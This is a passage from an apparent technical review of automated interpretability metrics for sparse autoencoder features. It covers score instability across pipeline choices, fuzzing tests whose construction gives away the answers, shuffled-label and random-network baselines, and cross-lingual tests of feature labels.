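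The corpus also determined which features received a score. Of the Pythia features, 258 were active somewhere in the Pile sample but only 215 in the Wikipedia sample. Requiring ten activating passages per feature would have removed about half of the Apertus features.

### Stable averages and unstable rankings

Average scores often stayed about the same while individual features changed rank, so reporting only the averages would hide these changes. On Pythia, the mean detection score was between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora, but the intraclass correlation (ICC) across those corpora was only 0.15.

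This matters when a researcher uses scores to select features, for example by studying the ten with the highest scores. To see whether two runs select the same features, van der Ben and colleagues divide the number of features in both top tens by the number in either. This ratio is the Jaccard overlap. They then divide it by the overlap expected from random selection and call the result the lift. For the top *k* of *N* features, they compute the chance level as

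chance overlap = k / (2N − k)

For the top 10 of 250, this is 10/490, or about 0.02. Two random selections would share only 0.4 features on average.

| Features in both top tens | Overlap | Lift over chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/19 = 0.05 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3/17 = 0.18 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 5/15 = 0.33 | 16 |
| 9 | 9/11 = 0.82 | 40 |
| 10 | 10/10 = 1 | 49 |

A lift of 2.6 sounds like a clear improvement on chance, but it means that nine of the ten features changed.

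Across draws, the lift for simulation was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus, so the top ten features from one draw were essentially unrelated to those from another. Detection did little better, at 2.1 and 1.0. Fuzzing had the highest lifts, 6.2 and 4.5, which correspond to about two shared features. When only the wording changed, the detection lift on Pythia was 43, which corresponds to about nine shared features.

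The explainer results show why the ICC and the lift can disagree. Detection on Pythia had an ICC of 0.75 across explainers, but its lift was only 2.56, meaning the two top tens shared one feature. The ICC covers all the features, including the clearly bad ones that both explainers fail to describe, while the lift depends only on the top ten. Many detection scores near the top are probably tied because they move in steps of 0.05. If so, the tie-breaking method partly determines which features make the top ten.

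The averages were not stable for every metric. Across draws, mean simulation and purity scores moved a great deal:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
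| 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Random selection of passages doesn't easily explain these shifts. If each feature gets its own random passages, the random differences should mostly cancel out over the 239 Pythia features, and the averages should differ by only a few hundredths, but the mean simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. The two models have different features, yet the five draws rank in the same order by mean simulation score in both models, with similar values. The same is true for purity.

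This suggests a cause that all features in a draw share, such as the order of the test passages or even an error in matching predictions to passages. The ICC for draws counts a shared shift as noise, which helps explain the negative values for simulation and purity. A matching error would also disrupt the rankings. The draw results for these two metrics may therefore be specific to this implementation, and they need replication. The detection averages show no such shift.

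### Similar labels with different scores

Comparing the labels from two runs can miss unstable scores, though it would take less compute than comparing the scores themselves. Van der Ben and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between label embeddings (lists of numbers like those in embedding scoring). This similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. On Pythia, it averaged 0.89 across draws, 0.85 across explainers and 0.84 across corpora, even where the scores were very unstable.

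One Pythia feature had the same printed label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", in three of the five draws. Its detection score was 0.65 in all three, but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Since the label didn't change, the differences in simulation score must come from some other part of the test. The unexplained shift between draws may also contribute.

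Labels with very different meanings can also score high on the similarity measure. One Apertus feature had a different label on each of the four corpora: titles and headings on the Pile, the ends of phrases on C4, passive constructions on Wikipedia and assembly code on GitHub. The average similarity of these labels was still 0.81. An average of 0.84 across corpora is therefore weak evidence that labels mean the same thing.

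Scores can also be similar when labels differ. Another Apertus feature was labeled as headings, physical properties, attributed statements and assembly code on the four corpora, with detection scores of 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65. The feature may have a broad function that looks different in each kind of text, or the labels may all be equally mediocre. When comparing models, we therefore can't take matching scores as evidence that two labels describe the same thing, or matching labels as evidence that the scores are reliable.

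### The pipeline against the SAE design

To compare all the factors at once, van der Ben and colleagues used a variance decomposition. It treats each score as a sum of parts:

score = overall average + feature + corpus + draw + explainer + SAE design

Each part's share is its estimated variance divided by the total variance. If the corpus part has a variance of 0.03 and the total is 0.10, the corpus accounts for 30%. The results also include a share for paraphrasing, although the printed equation has no term for it.

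| Model | Metric | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Pythia | Detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Pythia | Fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Pythia | Purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Apertus | Simulation | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Apertus | Detection | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
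| Apertus | Fuzzing | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |
| Apertus | Purity | 23% | 62% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

The paper's main text gives somewhat different values. The draw accounts for 59% of simulation variance on Pythia. The SAE design accounts for at most 11% of variance, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounts for 50%. In both versions, the pipeline accounts for more variance than the SAE design.

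The headline comparison sets the sum of four pipeline factors against one design factor, which favours the pipeline. When the factors are compared one at a time, the design still has a smaller share than any single pipeline factor in seven of the eight rows. The exception is detection on Apertus, where the design matters about as much as the draw and more than the explainer. This row arguably deserves the most weight, because detection is the most stable metric.

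A more serious problem is that the shares of variance don't seem to measure the same thing. The researchers can follow one feature's score across four corpora, but each SAE learns its own features, so they can only compare distributions of scores across SAE designs. On Pythia, the mean simulation score varied slightly more between the three designs (0.60 to 0.76) than between the four corpora (0.57 to 0.71), yet the corpus share is 38% and the design share is 2%. This is probably because the corpus share includes changes in individual features' scores, which mostly cancel out in the average, while the design share can't include them.

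The percentages also leave out stable differences between features. The five shares in each row add up to about 100%, so a share of 50% means half of the variance from these five factors, not half of all the variation in scores. Van der Ben and colleagues call the estimates approximate because they didn't test every combination of factors.

The small design shares might also mean that the tests are bad at detecting differences between SAEs. On Apertus, the sparsity figures imply that the standard SAE had about 4,100 features active per token, compared with about 160 for the other two. SAEs are supposed to be easier to interpret when few features are active at once. But the standard SAE's mean detection score was 0.618, almost identical to the Matryoshka SAE's 0.619.

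### From SAE designs to different models

The decomposition compares SAEs within one model, and the gap between two developers' models may be larger. But the experiments also kept the scorer and layer fixed, and two developers may use different scorers and layers. Chen's GPT-2 results showed that the scorer alone can make a noticeable difference. Applying the decomposition to comparisons between models is therefore an extrapolation, and the true balance could differ from the published one in either direction.

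Scores do pick up some large differences between groups of features. Using a single pipeline, Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.83 for SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.53 for its neurons, even after limiting the neurons to the 32 most active on each token. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found noticeably higher detection scores for features that reappear when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start than for features that don't. Neither result shows that a single feature's score is reliable, because noise in individual scores averages out over a large group.

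Differences between models are harder to attribute, even with a shared pipeline. Paulo and colleagues' median detection score was 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.74 for Gemma 2 9B. But the Llama SAE had twice as many features, and it was trained on the dataset the test passages came from. These differences could account for some or all of the gap in scores.

Van der Ben and colleagues' mean detection scores on the Pile rank Apertus and Pythia differently in two experiments. Apertus scored 0.694 and Pythia 0.655 in the corpus experiment, but Apertus scored 0.617 and Pythia 0.643 in the explainer experiment with Gemini Flash as explainer and scorer. The samples of features may have differed, but the descriptions of the two experiments give no obvious reason for Apertus to drop by almost 0.08. The largest gap in mean detection between SAE designs on Apertus was only slightly bigger, at 0.082. The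 researchers propose a stability check and a reporting checklist to catch such problems. Without repeated runs, a gap of 0.08 between two developers' average detection scores is weak evidence that one model's features are easier to describe.

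## Baselines a score must beat

The usual baseline for a fuzzing or detection score is 0.5, the score for guessing, but this can be too low. The way a test is built can reveal the answers, so that a rule that never uses the label scores far above 0.5. Features from an untrained network can also get high scores. Before comparing 0.84 for one model with 0.79 for another, we need to know the score each test would give without the right label and the score it would give without a trained model.

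### How a fuzzing test gives away its answers

An explanation-free rule uses only the construction of a test item, such as the positions of its marks, and ignores both the label and the text. Chen looked for such rules in the fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. The items for one feature come about as follows:

1. The pipeline finds the feature's strongest activation in a text and keeps the 17 tokens around it. In 91.3% of the activating passages, the strongest activation is on the centre token, the ninth.
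2. In an activating passage, the pipeline marks every token with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. The ninth token almost always gets a mark, and a passage gets 1.9 marks on average.
3. A non-activating passage has no active tokens to mark, so the pipeline picks tokens at random. It marks as many as the feature's average number of active tokens in activating passages, rounded up. This average includes weakly active tokens, which get no mark in step 2, so non-activating passages end up with more marks, 3.6 on average.
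4. The pipeline resets its random number generator before picking. The marks therefore fall on the same positions in all of a feature's non-activating passages, and almost never on the ninth token.

The rule "answer yes if the ninth token has a mark" would have a balanced accuracy of ½ (19/20 + 5/5) = 0.975 if the ninth token had a mark in 19 of a feature's 20 activating passages and in none of its 5 non-activating ones. Over the 1,001 stored runs, the rule averaged 0.979, while the language models that did the scoring averaged 0.838. The rule beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on 312 features and lost on 59, and it beat Llama 3.1 70B on 437 and lost on 23.

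A second rule uses only the number of marks. It outputs yes if that number differs from the number in the non-activating passages, and it scored 0.969.

Chen also gives the best score that any rule of this kind can reach:

highest balanced accuracy = ½ (1 + TV), where TV = ½ Σ | p₊(s) − p₋(s) |

Here s is the property the rule uses, such as the number of marks, and p₊(s) and p₋(s) are the shares of activating and non-activating passages with that value. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two groups have the same distribution of s and 1 when they share no values of s. Suppose every non-activating passage has four marks, while 50% of activating passages have one, 30% have two, 15% have three and 5% have four. Then TV = ½ (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.95) = 0.95, and a rule that only counts marks can score 0.975.

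The labels may still be good, and a scorer could reach 0.838 by applying a good label carefully. But we can't infer that from the score alone, because anyone can get a higher score without a label.

### The same weakness in other pipelines

Changing the windows doesn't necessarily remove the problem. On Neuronpedia's longer, uncentred windows for Gemma 2 2B, the centre rule falls to 0.552. But non-activating passages still get about twice as many marks as activating ones (19.9 against 9.2), so a rule that just counts marks scores 0.981, while the stored scorers averaged 0.794 on the same items. This result covers only 27 runs on 12 features.

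The current default in EleutherAI's delphi also leaves the strongest activation uncentred, but delphi's sampler always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a non-activating passage, plus at least one more. Only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there, so the rule "answer yes if the 25th token has no mark" scores 0.978. Centring the windows stops this rule from working, but a mark on the last token then identifies non-activating passages, and a rule based on that mark scores 0.994. Chen chose this second rule after seeing the data. Delphi also uses the same random seed to draw the explainer's examples and the test passages, so for every feature in Chen's build, 10 of the 50 test examples had already appeared in the explainer's prompt. This overlap can favour labels that describe those particular passages.

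The passages used in simulation have no marks, but their order or selection can still reveal information about the activations. OpenAI's files for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for all others has a mean correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, while GPT-4's predictions have a mean correlation of 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the passages in this order, so it can't have used the rule.

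The passage-level rule works because simulation pools tokens from active and inactive passages. In the earlier example, one passage had activations 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and 4, and a second had six zeros. Predicting 2 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second doesn't identify which tokens in the first passage are active, but the correlation is still √(12/68) = 0.42. On Chen's 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, predicting each passage's true average for all its tokens gives 0.288. A scorer can therefore beat GPT-4's published score just by recognising which passages are active.

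| Test | What gives the answer away | Explanation-free rule | Language-model scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | mark on the centre token | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi fuzzing, default settings | mark on the 25th token | 0.978 | – |
| OpenAI simulation, GPT-2 XL | order of the passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

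SAEBench, the test suite by Karvonen and colleagues, isn't in the table because it uses detection. Its scorer is given passages without marks, so a rule based on marks can't be applied, even though the 21-token windows are centred on the strongest activation in 180 of the 200 passages that Chen checked.

The first two rows show how average scores can mislead a comparison between developers. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing scores average 0.838 for OpenAI's GPT-2 small and 0.794 for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Both averages are well below what counting marks would give, so the gap of 0.044 is very weak evidence about the models and doesn't show that GPT-2's labels are better.

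### Do the scorers use these cues?

The fuzzing figures for stored runs depend partly on Chen's reconstruction of the marks. If Chen inferred the wrong version of the code, the marks in non-activating passages would fall in different places. If those marks were in random positions, the centre rule would score 0.880 on average, still above the scorers' 0.838, but it would beat the scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. The counting rule's result is safer because it doesn't depend on the positions.

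The scorers showed little sign of relying on the centre cue. For the first 50 features, Chen found 11 activating passages per scorer with no mark on the centre token. A scorer that followed the cue would have rejected them, but the three scorers accepted 9, 9 and 10. They also rejected all five non-activating passages with a mark there. These are very few passages, though. The scorers also did somewhat better on features where counting marks worked well, which could mean that they used the count or just that some features are easier for both.

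Chen also tested whether centred windows change the ranking of features. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. It scored the labels of 49 features by simulation, once on the stored passages and once on new ones without the centre cue. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The ranking on the stored passages agreed less with the centre rule's scores (0.51). So the test didn't show that the cue reorders features, but it could have missed a distortion, because in trials with artificial rankings it reliably detected one only when the cue made up most of the score.

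Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the new ones, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The new passages were also longer and included a larger share of inactive text, so the cue may explain only part of the drop. But people compare score levels across models, and here the level fell by almost a third with the same features, labels and scorer.

Scorers trained on such data are a bigger worry. Chen trained a small network on stored passages to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on features it hadn't seen, but the same network trained without labels scored 0.438, so most of the first score came from patterns in the passages. On the new passages, the network trained with labels scored 0.193. If a developer uses its own fine-tuned scorer, high scores may partly reflect what that scorer learned about the test format.

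### Shuffled labels

Researchers can check whether a score depends on the label by giving the scorer a different feature's label and leaving everything else unchanged. If the score stays high, the high score wasn't due to the label.

Chen used this control on the new passages, which are 64-token windows from ordinary web text. For each feature, five windows contain an activation at a random position and five are random text.

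| Prediction | Mean correlation over 49 features |
|---|---|
| centre token only | 0.003 |
| best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Jev with a shuffled label | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a shuffled label | 0.019 |
| true average of each passage | 0.166 |
| best position for each feature, chosen from the true activations | 0.171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the real label | 0.194 |
| Jev with the real label | 0.331 |

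Both scorers clearly used the labels. Jev also beat the two predictions that use the true activations, and a real scorer could do that only with information from the label and text. Most of Jev's score (0.285 of 0.331) came from picking out the right tokens within a passage, and 0.045 came from telling active passages from inactive ones. Llama's result is weaker because it beat the best position for each feature in only 25 of 49 cases.

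Detection also passes the shuffled-label check. Jev had a balanced accuracy of 0.803 on the unmarked stored passages of 50 features with each feature's own label, and 0.504 with shuffled labels. Chen doesn't report a shuffled-label run for the Gemini and Llama scorers that produced Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing scores, so we don't know how much of their 0.838 score depends on the labels.

Suppose developer A reports a fuzzing score of 0.85 and developer B reports 0.80, but with shuffled labels A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.50. A's labels improve its score by 0.10 and B's by 0.30, so B's lower score is better evidence that its labels describe its features. This would be hard to tell from the published scores alone.

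A label that outscores a shuffled one carries some information about its feature, but it may still be imprecise. In the earlier tennis example, the imprecise label "the word 'court'" would easily beat a random label about, say, chemistry.

Fuzzing can also be repaired directly, by marking each non-activating passage in the same positions as a randomly chosen activating passage of the same feature and length. TV is then zero on average, and no rule based on marks can do better than 0.5 in the long run. Chen proves this but hasn't built such a test.

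### Features of networks with random weights

A label can be accurate and still describe nothing that the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all current language models.) They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

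| Version | Weights | Vector for each input token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as it was before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | random, but always the same for a given token |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | random, as above | trained |
| Control | trained | new random numbers each time the token appears |

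Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 random features from each SAE, and the scores were measured as AUC for fuzzing and detection. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap was larger in small models such as Pythia-70M, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had also found that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

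A sample of 100 features per SAE is enough to rule out a large gap in average score but not a small one. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.015, and two averages can differ by about 0.04 by chance. Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds only on the smallest model.

The control helps explain the result. In a randomised network, the word "trainers" always enters as the same vector, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to it. An SAE can't do this in the control, where the word enters as a different vector each time. One feature from layer 12 of the untrained 6.9B model is active on "trainers" whatever the word means, in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. Its label begins "Nouns denoting people who train others", which doesn't fit the shoes, but a scorer could still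 use it to recognise many of the right passages.

Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* gave a similar explanation, that features that respond to one token are the easiest to label and predict. They also quoted Bricken and colleagues' experiment with random weights, which produced features for single tokens such as "span" and "file", along with others the researchers couldn't interpret.

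#### Measuring whether a feature follows a single token

Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate trained from random networks. They took each feature's strongest examples, computed the share of total activation that falls on each distinct token, and then computed the entropy of those shares:

H = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is token i's share of the activation, and H is in bits because the logarithm is base 2. H is 0 if all the activation is on "trainers", and 2 if it is spread evenly over "lease", "tenant", "landlord" and "rent".

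The average entropy rises from layer to layer in the trained models, as we would expect if later layers represent ideas that many different words can express. It stays lower in the randomised models. The control has high entropy throughout because its features respond to many unrelated tokens.

High entropy is therefore a good sign only when the label also scores well. In the randomised versions of the 6.9B model, label scores fall as entropy rises. This trend is weaker in the trained version, where some features have both high entropy and a high score. These features are active on many different words that one label covers, and they are rare in the randomised versions.

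Someone comparing two models could count these features instead of averaging all the scores. The counts would need care when the models come from different developers, because models split text into tokens differently. A word that is one token in one model may be three in another, which changes the entropy even if the features respond to the same words. The measure also uses only the examples that activate a feature most strongly, so it misses variety at lower activations.

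#### Structure that was in the text all along

One reply to these results is that the SAEs are not making a mistake. Text already has a sparse structure, since any passage contains only a few of the many words and subjects that exist, and a random network may preserve it. Heap and colleagues give a simple version of this argument. Suppose the input to a layer is

x = D z + noise

where z is a list of a few active features and each column of D is the direction of one of them. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the output is

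W x = (W D) z + W · noise

The directions are now the columns of WD, but the list z hasn't changed. An SAE trained on the output can therefore find the same features as before, although W contains no knowledge of language.

Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, which the equation leaves out. In small experiments, the researchers passed artificial data through a random two-layer network with a nonlinear step. SAEs needed fewer active features to reconstruct the output than to reconstruct the input, even when the input was pure noise. A random network may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. The experiments don't show which effect matters more in Pythia.

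I find this reply convincing as a defence of the labels, but it doesn't rescue the usual reading of the scores.

A feature labelled "the word 'trainers'" may respond to that word. If so, its high score is correct, but the score isn't evidence that the feature came from training. If models from two developers both have such a feature, the match may show only that both process English text. A developer could check how much of its average feature score remains in a randomised copy of its own model, although this requires training another SAE.

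### Dictionaries with random parts

The SAE can be partly random too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language models as they were and restricted what the SAE could learn. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** each feature's direction stays at its random starting value.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or higher.
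- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that determine when features are active stay random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

For the label test, Korznikov and colleagues took 200 features from each SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini wrote labels from up to 15 of the strongest passages and then classified 50 activating and 50 random passages. For BatchTopK, a common SAE design, the mean score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. They conclude that high label scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

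The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds, however. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and y any direction perpendicular to it. The direction

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 y

satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with y. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a feature can move a long way towards a useful direction without breaking the rule. The encoder was also free to learn, and it decides which text activates a feature. Since the label test only measures what activates a feature, it's not very surprising that this version did well.

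The frozen encoder is the harder test for labels. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, compared with at least two-thirds of the fully trained SAE's features, as implied by their mean score of 0.90. Label scores can therefore distinguish learned activation patterns from random ones on average, but a single feature that scores above 0.7 could come from either SAE.

The results on other tests are also more mixed than the paper's claim that the baselines match trained SAEs. Across two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on a test of how well a single feature predicts a concept, and in 20 of 30 on a test of whether changing features can edit one fact and leave others alone.

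Label scores can also miss serious faults in a dictionary. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs with only four features active per token, which had label scores similar to those of the standard SAEs but reconstructed the model's activations clearly worse. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common. If real dictionaries behave like this, two models could have equally high label scores while both dictionaries lack most of the rarer features. A subject missing from one model's dictionary might then still be present in that model.

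### How small a gap means anything

The gap between 0.90 and 0.88 comes from a single run. To see how much such averages vary by chance, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's label test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The mean was 0.839 and the standard deviation 0.004. For two single runs, the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level is

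2.78 × √2 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016

where 2.78 is the usual multiplier for an estimate from five runs. By this standard, a gap of 0.02 is just large enough to count. But the threshold comes from a different test on a different SAE, so it is only a rough guide to Korznikov and colleagues' result.

The threshold is also too low for comparing developers, because it applies only when the SAE and the pipeline are the same. Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and the label score wasn't one of them. When two developers' averages differ by 0.02 or 0.03, retraining either SAE from a new starting point might reverse their order.

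## Testing a label on text it was not written from

An explainer writes a label from a few dozen passages at most, but people use the label as a prediction about all text. The scorer's new passages test only part of that prediction, because they usually come from the same corpus as the explainer's examples. A label can score well on that corpus and fail on other kinds of text.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

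This problem is older than automatic labels. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, a 2018 language model, by reading the ten sentences that activated each neuron most strongly. With questions from Quora, one neuron seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. With sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. With sentences from novels, its top examples described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

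Many other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten lists but in only 14% of random lists of ten sentences. Across four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions in the model's activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a clear pattern in the top examples was weak evidence that the model had learned a concept in that direction.

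Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the narrow slice of language each dataset covers and to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. As a result, the most extreme sentences from one dataset tend to resemble each other whatever the neuron does. Within a single dataset, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. This held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

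SAE features should be cleaner than BERT's neurons, but a single feature can still respond to different things in different datasets. Van der Ben and colleagues describe one that activates on diseases in web text and on computer viruses in GitHub data.

### Writing new text to test a label

A label can cover text on which the feature is inactive, or leave out text on which it is active. Huang and colleagues measured both errors in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), using GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons. Even for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself rated as well explained, 36% of the strings that the labels picked out did not activate the neuron (precision 0.64), and the labels missed half of the strings that activated it (recall 0.50).

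A label can be much too broad and still fit every example the explainer was given. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as third-person singular verbs. Text written from that label didn't activate the feature, which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label fit the examples, but it was almost useless for predicting which other text would activate the feature.

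When new text fails to activate a feature, the problem may be the feature rather than its label. To separate the two, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their labels. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating examples of a feature and asked for ten similar new passages. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these passages that activate it.

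Tian and colleagues tested a Gemma 2 2B SAE with a million features. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Poor test passages don't seem to explain the low sensitivity. In a blind test, annotators judged 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples. However, only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features could be used, because the rest were too rare or were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples, so the share of insensitive features in the whole SAE could be quite different.

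One known cause is feature absorption. For example, a feature for mathematics may be inactive on algebra because the SAE also has a more specific algebra feature and activates only that one, which keeps the number of active features down. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider, so features from SAEs of different widths may have equally good labels but respond to different shares of the relevant text.

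Researchers can also look for text that activates a feature when it shouldn't. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Other researchers had treated this difference as a sign that a feature represents reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features.

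For features that passed this test, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and reworded the reasoning text so that it no longer activated them. No feature met all of the researchers' criteria, which were strict because they required a feature to respond to reasoning in any wording. But someone who labels a feature "reasoning" is claiming roughly that.

### The same sentence in four forms

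Translation is a more controlled test because it changes the text while keeping its meaning. Karne used Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert one into the other without loss, so two versions of a sentence can differ only in script.

Karne took 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts in four forms: English, Russian, Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic. Karne paired each sentence with a paraphrase, which native speakers checked, and with an unrelated sentence of similar length. Each text was run through Gemma 3 27B, and Karne used 16,384-feature Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to record which features were active at the last token.

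Before testing labels, Karne checked whether features carry meaning across languages. Karne measured the Jaccard overlap between two texts' sets of active features, averaged over all layers.

| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic | script | 0.73 |
| English and its paraphrase | wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | language | 0.50 |
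| English and the Russian paraphrase | script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

If each text had 20 active features, an overlap of 0.39 would mean about 11 shared features, and 0.13 would mean about five. The overlap for texts that share only their meaning peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The pattern was similar on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from a different team, though the overlaps were lower.

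Many features respond to meaning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, gives further examples from Claude 3 Sonnet. Features from an SAE trained only on text also responded to images, and a feature for security vulnerabilities was active on both vulnerable code and discussions of vulnerabilities. The paper calls these observations very preliminary.

For the label test, Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Neuronpedia's pipeline labelled these features, with Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash-Lite as explainers. Karne kept only labels about content, such as "Olympic athletes", and dropped those about spelling, script or language. A miss means that the feature is inactive on another version of the same sentence. The table gives the miss rates for Claude's labels.

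| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian was 30.1%, about four times the rate for reworded English, which was the largest gap in the 27B model. It was also about twice the rate for Russian. The Serbian-to-English ratio was only 1.4 at layer 16, and about 3.3 at layer 53 with Gemini's labels.

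The two Serbian scripts had almost the same miss rate at layer 16, but by layer 53 features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, with a 95% interval from 1.23 to 1.48. Gemini's labels gave a ratio of 1.36. Smaller models showed the same pattern. In Gemma 3 1B, the miss rate at the deepest layer tested was 54% for Serbian and 6% for reworded English.

These features were still far more active on Serbian translations than on unrelated text. At layer 53, they were inactive on about 95% of unrelated sentences. A label such as "Olympic athletes" can therefore identify the right subject without indicating that the feature responds to it less reliably in Serbian.

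Karne suggests that features are most reliable on the kinds of text the model saw most often in training. English makes up about 40% to 45% of pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text, while Russian makes up 6% to 7% and Serbian less than 0.3%. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but these figures are for the web in general, and Gemma's training mix may differ.

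### What counts as a miss

The fourfold gap partly reflects how Karne chose the features. Each had to be active on the English original and the Russian paraphrase, so it was likely to be active on the English paraphrase and the Russian original too, but not necessarily on Serbian text. Karne therefore treats the size of the gap between languages as an upper bound. The comparison between scripts doesn't have this problem, because Karne used neither script to choose features. The selection also excluded features that respond to a subject in English but not in Russian, and labels for those features may overstate their range even more.

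Reading only the last token is a more serious limitation. Neuronpedia's labels are based on activations anywhere in a passage, so a feature for Olympic athletes might be active on a skier's name and inactive by the end of the sentence. Word order also differs between languages, so the last token may follow different words. A miss in this study means the feature was inactive at the last token. Karne tried averaging over tokens and taking the maximum when comparing sets of features, but found that only the last token clearly separated related texts from unrelated ones. There is no similar check for the miss rates.

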